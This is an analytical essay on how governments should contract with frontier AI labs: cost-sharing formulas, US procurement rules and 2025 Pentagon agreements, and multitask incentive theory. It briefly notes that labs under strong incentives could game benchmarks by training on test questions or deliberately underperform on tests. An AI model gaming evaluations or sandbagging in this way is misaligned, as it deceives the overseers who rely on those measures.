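# Whether low-powered contracts suit frontier AI contractors when states compete

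## Contract types, and how governments now buy frontier AI work

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and private companies build them. A government that wants such systems, or wants to influence how they are developed, can regulate the companies, take them over, start its own laboratory or hire the companies to do the work. If it hires them, it has to decide how much their profit should depend on what the work costs, how fast it goes and how well the product performs. Procurement officials know this problem well from buying warships, aircraft and rockets.

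Under a low-powered contract, a company's profit depends very little on how quickly or cheaply it works. The case for using one in frontier AI is that a company with little to gain from saving time or money also has little to gain from skimping on safety. The objections include some old worries about public contracting and some newer ones about AI. Contractors that lose nothing when costs rise may not control them. A government racing a rival state may press for speed whatever the contract says. Outsiders may be unable to tell how much safety work a laboratory does, and a company may earn far more from selling powerful AI than from any government contract.

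The sponsor is the government, or group of governments acting jointly, that pays for the work, and the contractor is the company that does it. Economists call them the principal and the agent. The "power" of a contract is how strongly the contractor's profit depends on things the contractor can influence. Profit can depend on costs, if the contractor bears a share of its own spending and so loses money when the work runs over budget and keeps money when it saves. It can also depend on bonuses, if the sponsor pays more for early delivery or a better product. Both are often called "incentives", but a contract can have one without the other.

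### The payment formula

The cost side fits into one line:

payment = C + F + s(T − C)

C is the actual cost of the work. The parties agree beforehand on a target cost, T, and a target fee, F. The sharing ratio, s, is the fraction of each dollar of overrun that the contractor bears, or of each dollar of saving that it keeps. The contractor's profit is the payment minus C, which equals F + s(T − C).

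Suppose a sponsor and a laboratory agree on a target cost of $1,000m and a target fee of $70m. The laboratory's profit then depends on the final cost and the sharing ratio as follows.

| Actual cost | Profit at s = 0 | Profit at s = 0.5 | Profit at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900m | $70m | $120m | $170m |
| $1,000m | $70m | $70m | $70m |
| $1,200m | $70m | −$30m | −$130m |

In the bottom row, the work runs $200m over target. At s = 0 the sponsor pays $1,270m and absorbs the entire overrun. At s = 0.5 it pays $1,170m, and the laboratory's half of the overrun eliminates its fee and leaves it with a $30m loss. At s = 1 the sponsor pays $1,070m, the same as if the work had come in on target, and the laboratory loses $130m. The formula treats good and bad spending alike. An extra $50m of safety testing would not reduce the laboratory's profit at s = 0 but would reduce it by the full $50m at s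 = 1. The safety argument for a low sharing ratio starts from this difference.

Bonuses for speed or results need another term. Suppose the sponsor keeps s at 0 but adds $2m for each day the laboratory delivers early. This contract has no power on costs but a great deal on speed, since finishing 35 days early doubles the fee. Safety effort takes time as well as money, so a sponsor that repaid every dollar of testing but also paid this bonus would remove only part of the reason to cut testing short.

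American officials could not write exactly that contract under the ordinary rules. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most US government purchasing. The part on contract types in its current model text, posted as *FAR Overhaul*, says an incentive contract may not reward anything besides cost control unless it also contains a cost incentive or constraint. The drafters were worried that a sponsor might pay a bonus for a result that cost more than it was worth. They also warn that a contract focused on a single goal may jeopardise control over the others. They list cost, delivery and technical performance as goals, but not safety.

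### The main types

A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract has s = 0. The sponsor repays allowable costs (those the rules accept) and pays a fee that stays the same whatever the work costs. In the completion form, the contractor owes a specified end product, and if the money runs out first, the government may pay the additional costs without raising the fee. In the term form, the contractor owes a stated level of effort over a stated period and collects the fee if the government finds its performance satisfactory. The term form is about as low-powered as a contract gets, but the contractor still carries some risk, because it bears any costs above the agreed ceiling that the contracting officer hasn't approved.

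US regulation, citing two statutes, bans "cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost" contracts, in which the fee grows with actual cost. A fee of 7 per cent, for example, comes to $70m if the work costs $1,000m and $84m if it costs $1,200m. The sharing ratio is then negative, at −0.07, and the contractor can raise its fee by wasting money. The ban also covers subcontracts under any prime contract that is not firm-fixed-price. A flat fee is therefore the lowest-powered option the law allows, so the case for low-powered contracts is a case for a flat fee.

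Cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts fall between firm-fixed-price and cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The parties set a target cost, a target fee and a formula for sharing any difference between actual and target cost, normally with a minimum and a maximum fee. If the laboratory in the example has a sharing ratio of 0.5 and a minimum fee of $20m, its fee falls from $70m to $20m as the overrun rises to $100m. Beyond that, the fee stays at $20m, as it would under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, so the $30m loss in the table cannot happen.

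A fixed-price incentive contract uses the same kind of formula but has a price ceiling instead of a fee floor, which has the opposite effect on the contract's power. With a ceiling of $1,150m and the same ratio of 0.5, a laboratory that spends $1,200m loses $50m and pays for every further dollar itself. The power of a contract can therefore change partway through, just when a project is in trouble.

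A firm-fixed-price contract has s = 1. The sponsor pays the agreed sum and the contractor keeps whatever it does not spend. The regulation reserves this type for work with clear specifications and a price that officials can judge fair at the outset. The label "fixed price" can mislead, though, because under a firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contract the government pays a set sum for a set amount of work on a research question, whatever the results. A contractor that honours such a contract cannot increase its profit by working fewer hours, so in practice the contract is much closer to the term form of cost-plus-fixed-fee than to an ordinary fixed-price contract.

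Award fees have no fixed place on the scale because no formula sets them. Officials periodically review cost, schedule and technical performance and decide, at their sole discretion, how much of a fee pool the contractor has earned. A contractor whose overall performance is below satisfactory earns nothing, and it cannot earn missed fees later. The power of the incentive depends on the size of the pool and how officials grade. If they mark a contractor down for every overrun, the sharing ratio is in effect above zero, even though the contract doesn't specify one.

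A milestone payment is a fixed sum that the sponsor pays when the contractor delivers a defined result. If milestone payments make up the whole price, the contractor bears its own costs, as at s = 1, and is not paid until it delivers, which rewards speed even without a bonus for it.

### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

Frontier laboratories already work for the US government, on terms nearer the fixed-price end of the range. In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200m. A month later its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office listed awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200m ceiling (CDAO, 2025).

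All four agreements appear to have the same form. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a database entry that reproduces the official notice of the OpenAI award, describes a "fixed amount" prototype "other transaction agreement", with $1,999,998 committed at signing. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists three more in identical terms, including the dollar amount, for Anthropic, Google's public-sector arm and a firm called AIQ Phase LLC. The notice does not mention xAI, but AIQ Phase is almost certainly its contracting entity, because the Pentagon named only four laboratories that day and the other three have agreements in their own names.

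Congress created other transaction agreements so that agencies could buy research and prototypes outside most ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon's notices do not define "fixed amount". The natural reading is that the government pays sums agreed in advance and does not reimburse costs, which would put the sharing ratio at or near 1. The breakdown of those sums and the results that trigger them are not public.

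The Pentagon committed only $2m to each company at signing, 1 per cent of the $200m ceiling. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI, last modified on 31 March 2026, still shows total commitments of about $2.0m, although the possible end date had by then moved from June 2026 to June 2027. OpenAI may have received more money through separate agreements that this entry does not cover. Even the full $200m would have equalled only 2 per cent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*.

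The money also pays for work that falls short of building a frontier model. The notices describe developing "prototype frontier AI capabilities", but CDAO describes a "commercial-first approach" and "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI system carries out chains of tasks with limited supervision. The fullest account of the terms is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief officials on model performance and likely trends, and run exercises in forecasting the risks of coming models.

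All four contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, which does point towards development. But refining a model for a customer is a much smaller job than training one, and $2m, or even $200m, would cover little of the cost of training. These agreements are therefore weak evidence about how a laboratory would behave under a development contract worth billions. They do show what kind of contract both sides are used to. HigherGov lists the OpenAI agreement as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the federal rules on how contractors measure and allocate their costs. Under the ordinary rules, a contractor on a cost-reimbursement contract needs accounts that can separate the contract's costs from those of its other work. A laboratory that trains one model for both the sponsor and its own paying customers might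 find that hard, and the 2025 agreements gave OpenAI no reason to prepare for it.

What happened to these agreements later depended on which uses they permitted. The Intercept reports that Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks unless the deal barred domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" and banned its services from government use. A federal judge later overturned the decision. OpenAI, Google and xAI reached follow-up agreements. OpenAI's, dated 27 February, commits the company to embedding its engineers with the military.

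### Executive Order 14402

Since the spring of 2026, federal policy has pushed ordinary contracts further towards high power. Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 30 April, makes fixed-price contracts with "performance-based considerations" the default. This raises power in both of its forms, because a fixed price makes the contractor bear its own overruns and performance terms tie its profit to results. Trump objected that cost-reimbursement contracts give contractors little reason to control costs, and he cited about $120 billion committed to consulting contracts of that type in fiscal year 2024.

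Under the order, a contracting officer who wants any other type of contract must justify it in writing to the head of the agency. The head must also give written approval if the contract is worth more than $100m at the Department of War (the Pentagon), $35m at NASA, $25m at the Department of Homeland Security or $10m at any other agency, including the Department of Energy. Agency heads also had 90 days to review their ten largest non-fixed-price contracts and try to renegotiate them.

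A contract to develop a frontier model would far exceed any of these thresholds, so the order's exceptions matter. The order exempts research and development, and pre-production development of major systems, from approval by the agency head and from the review of existing contracts. Under the order, officials may still use cost reimbursement for such work, but only as an exception that they justify in writing.

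*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum of 25 June, is more lenient than the order itself. It gave agencies model text to adopt by 15 July, which requires the formal justification only for contracts at or above the thresholds and exempts research and development altogether. Under a separate provision, a contracting officer who chooses cost reimbursement must still record why a fixed price is unsuitable and how the agency plans to move to fixed prices for the same need in future. Someone at least one level above that officer must also approve the plan for the purchase. A flat-fee contract for frontier AI research would therefore need written reasons but, under the current text, no signature from a cabinet secretary.

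Outside research, the rules give officials a reason to use bonuses. The National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) says that fixed-price contracts with award fees or incentives do not need the new approval if the extra money depends solely on factors other than cost, and predicts that agencies will use more of them. Level-of-effort contracts do not get this exemption, even though their price is fixed. The June text groups them with cost-reimbursement contracts, presumably because they pay for effort rather than results.

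The rules are not yet final. The council that writes the regulation published formal proposals on 18 September 2026 for the part on contract types and other parts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Comments are due by 19 October, and the council has given no date for the final version.

Neither the order nor the memorandum's guidance mentions AI, so we can only infer how they apply to a laboratory. Much would depend on how officials classified the purchase. They could repay costs and add a flat fee if they treated building a new model as research and development, but not if they treated it as buying a commercial product, because the regulation bars cost reimbursement for commercial products and services. Laboratories sell their models to the public, and the Pentagon calls its own approach "commercial-first". Officials might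 also avoid most of these rules by using an "other transaction" agreement, as they did in 2025.

### Laboratories as contractors to a public project

Some writers on AI governance want governments to go well beyond prototypes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs with companies, through what he calls a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. It would start with a pilot project, gradually increase investment and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. He expected a single training run to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford. He thought a joint project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one led by a technology giant or a single nation. He stressed access to advanced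 chips as the inducement, since anyone who wanted to train at the frontier would have to join.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a more drastic arrangement, in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas). Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should do this. She recommends seven safety features, including protocols for pausing the work, a board with binding authority over new training runs and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

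Neither author lists the contractor's fee among the main elements of the scheme. Both focus on who joins, who decides and who can call a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence, may allow the government to compel companies to accept contracts, although the feasibility of doing so for AI is contested. If the government could compel them, the fee would no longer need to be large enough to attract a laboratory, but it would still affect how the laboratory's managers divided staff, computing power and time once the work had begun.

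## The case for weak incentives when safety effort is hard to measure

The economic case for low-powered contracts grew out of an attempt to explain why most employees earned fixed wages, often in jobs with good measures of output. Economists had long assumed that employers would tie pay to output if they could measure it, and would hold back only because variable pay exposes employees to risk. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained the prevalence of fixed wages by pointing out that most jobs have several parts, some much easier to measure than others. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores will probably raise scores, but it may also reduce teaching of whatever the tests leave out, such as creative thinking, because the bonus affects how teachers divide their time as well as how hard they work.

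A frontier laboratory also has to divide its time. A sponsor can easily check when a model arrived and how it scored on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). It is much harder to check how thoroughly the staff looked for dangerous behaviour, or whether they stopped because a deadline was close. Holmström and Milgrom wrote about teachers, builders and sales staff, so applying their theory to AI laboratories is an inference.

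### How the model works

Let t1 be the effort a contractor puts into capability and t2 the effort it puts into safety. These efforts give the sponsor a benefit, B(t1, t2), and impose a private burden on the contractor, K(t1, t2). The burden covers things the sponsor doesn't reimburse, such as managers' attention and the other projects the contractor's best engineers could have worked on.

The sponsor cannot see either kind of effort. It sees only signals, each equal to the true effort plus random noise:

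x1 = t1 + noise

x2 = t2 + noise

The noisier the signal, the harder the task is to judge. A task that nobody can measure at all has a signal with infinite variance. The sponsor pays a fixed fee plus a bonus on each signal:

payment = F + a1·x1 + a2·x2

In a low-powered contract the bonus rates, a1 and a2, are close to zero.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far short of the target as the month ends, or has already reached it, she may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month. The straight-line formula is more than a convenience because it pays the same for every unit, which gives her no reason to delay sales. Milestone payments, which arrive all at once on delivery, resemble the monthly bonus.

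The contractor weighs its expected payment against its burden and the risk it bears. If the two sources of noise are independent, the cost of that risk is ½r(a1²σ1² + a2²σ2²), where r is the contractor's aversion to risk and the σ² terms are the variances of the noise. The sponsor has to offer enough for the contractor to sign, so it ends up paying for both the burden and the risk. The best contract therefore maximises

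B(t1, t2) − K(t1, t2) − ½r(a1²σ1² + a2²σ2²)

given that the contractor will choose whatever efforts suit it. The fixed fee, F, does not appear here because it only settles how the two sides share the gains. How much a sponsor pays and how strongly it ties the payment to results are separate decisions, and a low-powered contract can be a generous one.

### Dividing ten units of attention

Suppose the contractor's burden is ½(t1 + t2 − 10)², where t1 and t2 are the units of attention it gives to capability and safety. The burden is lowest when total attention is 10 units, so the contractor will do that much work without a bonus, but finds any more a strain. Suppose also that the sponsor values the result at the square root of t1·t2, so a model is worth nothing if either capability or safety gets no attention. The sponsor can measure capability perfectly but cannot measure safety effort at all.

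| Bonus per unit of capability | Capability effort | Safety effort | Contractor's burden | Value to sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Under a flat fee, the contractor supplies 10 units of attention and doesn't care how it divides them, so the sponsor can ask for 5 units on safety and 5 on capability. With a bonus of 2 per unit of capability work, the contractor earns 2 for each unit it moves from safety to capability, with no extra effort. It moves all of them, then adds 2 more units, stopping when the bonus no longer justifies further work. The sponsor gets 20 per cent more work, pays a bonus of 24 and receives nothing of value. A bonus of 0.1 does nearly as much damage, because in this example moving attention takes no effort.

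If the sponsor could measure both kinds of effort, it would do best to pay 0.5 per unit for each. The contractor would then supply 5.25 units of each, and the value net of its burden would be 5.125, compared with 5 under the flat fee. The sponsor therefore loses about 2 per cent because it cannot measure safety. The loss is this small only because the contractor does so much work without a bonus.

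Holmström and Milgrom proved more generally that if a contractor can move attention freely between a measurable task and an unmeasurable one, and the job is worthless without the unmeasurable one, the best linear contract pays no bonus. Any bonus for measured results drives the unmeasured effort to zero, and a fine for them drives the measured effort to zero. Unlike the older explanation of fixed wages, the result holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

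Holmström and Milgrom applied their argument to building work. Homeowners rarely put a bonus for timely completion into a remodelling contract, although delays are common and can be very disruptive, while commercial buyers often include one. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to quality control. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify the quality they want and check that they got it. A homeowner who paid for speed would have little protection against careless work. A sponsor buying a new frontier model is probably closer to the homeowner, since it can verify the delivery date but has no accepted standard for how much testing is enough.

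### When attention does not move so freely

Safety researchers cannot all quickly become capability researchers, so the example exaggerates how easily a laboratory can move its effort. Adding a penalty of 0.05(t1 − t2)² to the burden allows for this by making uneven effort more burdensome. A bonus of 2 for capability now produces 10.5 units of capability effort and 0.5 of safety effort, worth about 2.3 to the sponsor, which is less than half of what the flat fee buys. The best bonus rises from zero to about 0.06 per unit, roughly an eighth of what the sponsor would pay if it could measure both tasks.

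Holmström and Milgrom give a general formula for this bonus when the second task is unmeasurable and the contractor does at least some of each:

a1 = (B1 − B2·K12/K22) / (1 + rσ1²(K11 − K12²/K22))

B1 and B2 are the values to the sponsor of a little more capability effort and safety effort, respectively. K11 and K22 measure how fast the burden of each additional unit of a task grows as the contractor does more of it, and K12 measures how much the burden of one task rises with work on the other. The ratio K12/K22 is the amount of safety effort the contractor drops for each unit of capability effort it adds, about 0.8 in the modified example. The numerator is the value of the capability gained minus the value of the safety lost. The denominator shrinks the bonus further if the contractor dislikes risk and the capability measure is noisy.

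If the safety lost is worth more than the capability gained, the formula gives a negative bonus, which is a fine for high scores. A laboratory could avoid the fine by deliberately doing worse on the tests, so the sponsor's practical choice is to set the bonus at zero.

A negative K12 would reverse the argument. Working on capability would then make safety work easier, so a capability bonus would increase safety effort and the sponsor should offer a larger one. For example, engineers who build good tools for inspecting a model while improving it may find it easier to check the model for dangerous behaviour. But when a laboratory holds back a finished model for two more months of testing, it gives up two months it could have spent on the next one. The case for a flat fee is therefore strongest for testing and delay, and weaker for safety research that shares staff and tools with ordinary development.

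### What the flat-fee result assumes

A flat fee produces no effort from a contractor that will not work without a bonus. This would be the case in the example if the burden were ½(t1 + t2)², which is lowest at zero effort. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people on the job may enjoy working up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. For a company, the willingness to work could come from scientific interest, professional pride or the hope of later contracts. The contract can also require some effort, since the term form of cost-plus-fixed-fee obliges the contractor to provide a stated level. However, that obligation covers only total effort and does not specify how much goes to safety.

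The contractor must also be willing to split its effort as the sponsor asks. In the model it is willing because the split makes no difference to it. Even a slight private preference for capability work would end that willingness.

The case for weak incentives also requires the sponsor to regard safety effort as essential. In the first example, the bonus of 2 leaves the contractor with a burden of 2, which the sponsor pays for. If the sponsor thought 12 units of untested capability were worth more than 7, as a government that fears a rival might well think, it would prefer the bonus to the flat fee.

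Ownership also complicates applying the theory to private laboratories. Holmström and Milgrom distinguish employees from independent contractors by who owns the assets they work with. A flat wage is best for an employee who looks after a firm-owned asset whose value is hard to measure. An independent contractor keeps any gain in its asset's value, so under a flat fee it would spend too much effort on the asset and too little on current output. The best contract therefore includes strong incentives for output. They cite fast-food chains, where franchisees pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay.

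By this test an AI laboratory looks more like a franchisee, because it owns its models and its reputation. The effect of a contract on safety depends on which of these matters more to the laboratory. A laboratory building a reputation for safe products has its own reason to take care, so a bonus for output would do less harm. But if it mainly wants a more capable model to sell, it has a reason to neglect safety even under a flat fee. If the sponsor insisted on owning the finished model, the relationship would be closer to employment, where the case for a flat fee is stronger.

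### A safety measure that costs $50m

Safety effort also costs money, and here the sharing ratio matters more than any bonus. Suppose a laboratory's staff want to add a $50m safety measure that the contract does not require, such as another round of tests after a model behaves oddly. Under the payment formula, the measure costs the laboratory nothing at s = 0, $25m at s = 0.5 and $50m at s = 1. If the target fee is $70m, the laboratory would lose 36 per cent of it at s = 0.5 and 71 per cent at s = 1.

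The same arithmetic applies to cuts. A laboratory that quietly drops $50m of planned testing keeps all of that money under a firm fixed price and none of it under a flat fee. The sharing ratio would matter much less if the contract listed the tests and the sponsor could verify them, because the parties would then include them in the target cost. But a sponsor can seldom list every sensible precaution before the model exists.

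A sharing ratio of zero removes one reason for a contractor to avoid spending on safety, but it doesn't otherwise encourage that spending. It also reimburses extra capability work on the same terms, which leaves room for slack, and it doesn't address the time that testing takes.

The sponsor signs a contract with a company, but researchers and their managers decide when to stop testing. Andersson (2009), in *A Trickle-Down Theory of Incentives with Applications to Privatization and Outsourcing*, examines how incentives pass between these levels. In a simplified version of his model, a sponsor pays managers a share β of measured cost savings, and the managers decide what share, m, to pass on to the worker. If the managers are indifferent to risk, they choose

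m = β / (1 + rv)

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and v is the variance of the measure. If rv = 1, a worker gets half the incentive that the managers face. If β = 0, the worker gets none. In the full model, where work has a quality side as well as a cost side, weaker cost-saving incentives for managers lead, under what Andersson considers plausible circumstances, to more attention to quality by the people doing the work. For a laboratory this would mean that a flat fee reaches the test team, provided the company has no other reason to press its staff to save money.

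The theory can also support keeping work in-house instead of hiring private contractors. Andersson finds that the harder it is to measure quality, the more a sponsor gains from using its own managers, whose incentives to save money are weaker. He also summarises a 1997 model of prison privatisation by Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, in which a private warden has too much reason to cut costs and too little to find ways to improve quality, while a public warden has too little reason to do either. A laboratory on a flat fee may resemble the public warden, because it would have less reason to skimp on known precautions but also little financial reason to devise better ones. That is a drawback in a field where many of the methods do not exist yet.

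### Quality that appears only in use

Procurement economists reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) studies a regulated monopoly that can cut its costs by working harder or by lowering quality. The right contract depends on when buyers learn about quality.

Buyers can judge the quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after they have bought it. Current sales therefore contain no information about quality, so the regulator cannot use them to reward it. Laffont and Tirole point out that the cost-reimbursement rule must then both encourage saving and protect quality, and that these purposes conflict. Repaying little of the firm's costs encourages it to save money, which it may do partly by cutting quality, while repaying most of them protects quality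 but allows some waste. Holmström and Milgrom cite this work as part of the explanation for cost-plus contracts in procurement.

Stronger cost incentives can work when a firm depends on future sales. Disappointed customers do not come back, so a firm that cares about next year's income has its own reason to maintain quality. The regulator can therefore make it bear more of its costs. Economists express this concern for the future as a discount factor. A firm with a factor of 0.9 values $100m of profit next year at $90m today, while a firm with a factor of 0.5 values it at $50m. The closer the factor is to 1, the stronger the cost incentives can be.

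Buyers can inspect the quality of a search good before they pay, so the regulator can encourage quality by rewarding sales. Laffont and Tirole show that greater concern for quality may then favour either cost-plus or fixed-price contracts, depending on whether quantity and quality are net substitutes or net complements (roughly, whether higher output goes with worse or better quality).

An AI model is partly a search good, which buyers can inspect before purchase, and partly an experience good, whose quality they learn only through use. A sponsor can test before accepting delivery how often a model complies with harmful requests, but it cannot easily test how the model will behave in rare situations or over months of unsupervised work. Repeat business gives laboratories some reason to protect the quality that sponsors cannot test, since they release new models often and may want further government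 contracts. This should work fairly well against frequent, visible faults. It is much weaker against a rare disaster, which might not happen until the laboratory has collected several more contracts, and might do far more harm than the laboratory could ever lose in sales. Concern for future income lets a regulator use stronger incentives for an ordinary product, but it therefore offers less reassurance about the worst AI risks.

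### Unfinished designs

Homeowners may avoid completion bonuses for the simpler reason that they often change their minds about the design, and each change would void the deadline. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge this in a footnote. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, built a theory of procurement on this kind of problem, drawing on private construction.

In Bajari and Tadelis's model, a buyer decides how much to spend on a detailed design before work begins. A more detailed design costs more but leaves fewer surprises later. Under a fixed price, the contractor has a strong reason to control costs, but any change to the design forces the parties to renegotiate. Under cost-plus, the contractor has less reason to economise but can accept a change without a dispute over the price, since the buyer pays for the extra work. A complex project is expensive to design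 fully, so the buyer leaves more of it unsettled and expects more changes. Bajari and Tadelis therefore conclude that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fixed price would save $100m through tighter cost control, but each change of plan would cost $15m in bargaining and delay, on top of the work itself. Six changes would cost $90m, so the fixed price would still be cheaper. Seven would cost $105m, so the sponsor would do better to reimburse costs.

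A working-paper version, *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, also shows when a plain fixed-price or cost-plus contract beats other incentive contracts, which would help explain why both are so common.

Some field evidence suggests that renegotiation is expensive. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) analyses bids for highway repair contracts, which buyers frequently change after choosing the lowest bidder. It estimates that the costs of dealing with these changes significantly affect what firms bid, so the buyer may pay for disputes in advance through a higher price. Highway repair is routine compared with training a frontier model, so the problem is probably worse in AI, although the study cannot show this.

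Frontier development fits the model well. Before training begins, nobody can list all the dangerous abilities an AI system might have or all the tests its developers will need. The pause protocols that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends are also hard to price in advance. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor could claim more money for each unplanned pause, so the sponsor might hesitate to order one. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the sponsor repays the allowable costs of the pause and the fee does not change. The fit is weaker for smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model for intelligence analysts, where the two sides can agree on most requirements at the start.

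The argument rests on uncertainty about what the work will involve, so it would hold even if the sponsor could measure safety perfectly. But it gives no reason to avoid a bonus for speed, which has to come from Holmström and Milgrom's point that tasks compete for the contractor's attention.

### Whether strong incentives really reduce quality

One of several scandals Holmström uses to illustrate the theory is the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Before the spill, BP encouraged its exploration arm to search for oil more aggressively, which he thinks probably contributed to the disaster. Successful exploration was easier to measure than careful maintenance, and a short delay in repairing a backup system may have seemed to carry little risk. An AI laboratory that postpones a test to meet a launch date is making a similar choice. However, the spill had many proposed causes, and a single disaster cannot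 show how much each contributed.

Holmström's other cases involve people who falsified the measure. Managers at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet daily sales goals, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6m and led to $185m in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure over test results, an investigation found cheating at 44 of 56 schools and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. A laboratory whose bonus depended on benchmark scores could cheat similarly by training its model on the test questions. Holmström picked these cases because something went wrong, so a sponsor cannot use them to estimate how often strong incentives have this effect.

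Firms' choices provide more systematic evidence. Holmström and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics companies, many of which employed their own sales staff in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show whether the companies would have lost quality by choosing differently.

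Experiments can come closer to a direct test. The preliminary paper *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts* (Nuno-Ledesma, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants acted as contractors and divided effort between two tasks, A and B. Both tasks raised a performance score that determined participants' pay and a quality score that determined the sponsor's earnings, but the two scores weighted the tasks differently. The mismatch was mild in one group, where task B contributed about three times as much to quality as task A and the payment formula encouraged about 1.3 times as much effort on B as on A. It was severe in the other group, where task B contributed about seven times as much to quality as task A, but task A contributed five times as much to pay as task B.

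Each participant worked under a strong piece rate and a weak one. According to the theory, the strong rate suits the mild mismatch and the weak rate suits the severe one. The paper's formula gives rates of about 5.4 and 1.9 per unit of measured performance.

Participants favoured the task that paid better and neglected the other, as the theory predicts. But in the severe group, the strong rate increased effort on both tasks and raised quality. It was still not worthwhile in the model, because the extra quality was worth less than the extra effort cost. Effort rose on both tasks because the experiment was designed so that the cost of effort on one did not depend on effort on the other. Participants therefore never had to take attention away from task B to do more of task A. The experiment confirms that people follow a misleading measure, but it does not test the claim that matters most for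 AI safety, that rewarding capability takes effort away from safety. It even suggests that a strong incentive might waste the sponsor's money without reducing safety effort if a laboratory's safety staff were fully separate from its capability staff.

Nuno-Ledesma gave the weak rate to the group with the mild mismatch, for which the strong rate is better in theory. The sponsor's profit fell by less than predicted, and the participants' own earnings did not fall. The participants worked harder on both tasks than their pay justified. This supports the assumption that people do some work without a bonus, at least in a laboratory experiment with modest stakes. A company answerable to investors may do less unrewarded work.

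The field evidence that Nuno-Ledesma reviews is mixed. Hong and colleagues (2018) found in a workplace experiment that workers raised output in ways that increased their pay, at the expense of hard-to-measure aspects of quality. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why quality was about the same under piece rates as under flat pay. They too found evidence that workers neglect important parts of a job that earn them little. But if quality can hold up under piece rates, strong incentives do not always do visible damage, and the size of the effect in a frontier laboratory remains a guess.

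## The objection that reimbursed costs breed slack and gold-plating

A laboratory whose costs are reimbursed loses nothing by spending another $50m, whether on safety or on experiments that nobody needs. American politicians have objected to this for years. *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Besser, 2025) recounts President Obama's 2011 promise to end cost-plus contracts that ran up bills for the public. Congress wrote a preference for fixed prices into its 2017 defence act and repealed it in the 2022 act, according to Jenner & Block's *The Fix Is In*. Trump's order of April 2026 revived the preference across the government, on the grounds that cost reimbursement causes "unpredictable costs, bloated overhead, and weak performance incentives" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*).

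France went further when its arms agency began moving from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts in the late 1980s. Nearly all French weapons contracts now have fixed prices. Euske and Wang report in *Cost Efficiency of Defense Procurement* that overruns still happen but tend to be relatively modest. The agency was also restructuring the whole industry at the time, so the change in contracts may be only part of the reason.

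The evidence from French city transport is more systematic. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, estimated how efficient the operators were and how hard their managers worked, then compared the existing contracts with the best ones an authority could write without knowing a firm's true efficiency. Cost-plus contracts did worse than any of those best contracts. In related work, Gagnepain and Ivaldi found that operators put more effort into cutting costs under fixed-price contracts. But a bus service is much easier to check than safety testing.

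### How the waste builds up

Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, expected cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts to weaken cost control at American weapons firms. Holding costs down is unpleasant because managers have to refuse requests and push their staff, and under a fixed fee they give up no profit if they stop.

A firm that expects the government to repay its costs can win the contract with a low estimate and reveal the real figure later. The military may quietly encourage this because a programme that looks cheap is easier to fund. When the overrun arrives, the firm can blame inflation, changed requirements or the novelty of the work. All of these may be real, and officials can rarely tell how much each one added, so they find it hard to hold the overrun against the firm when they award the next contract.

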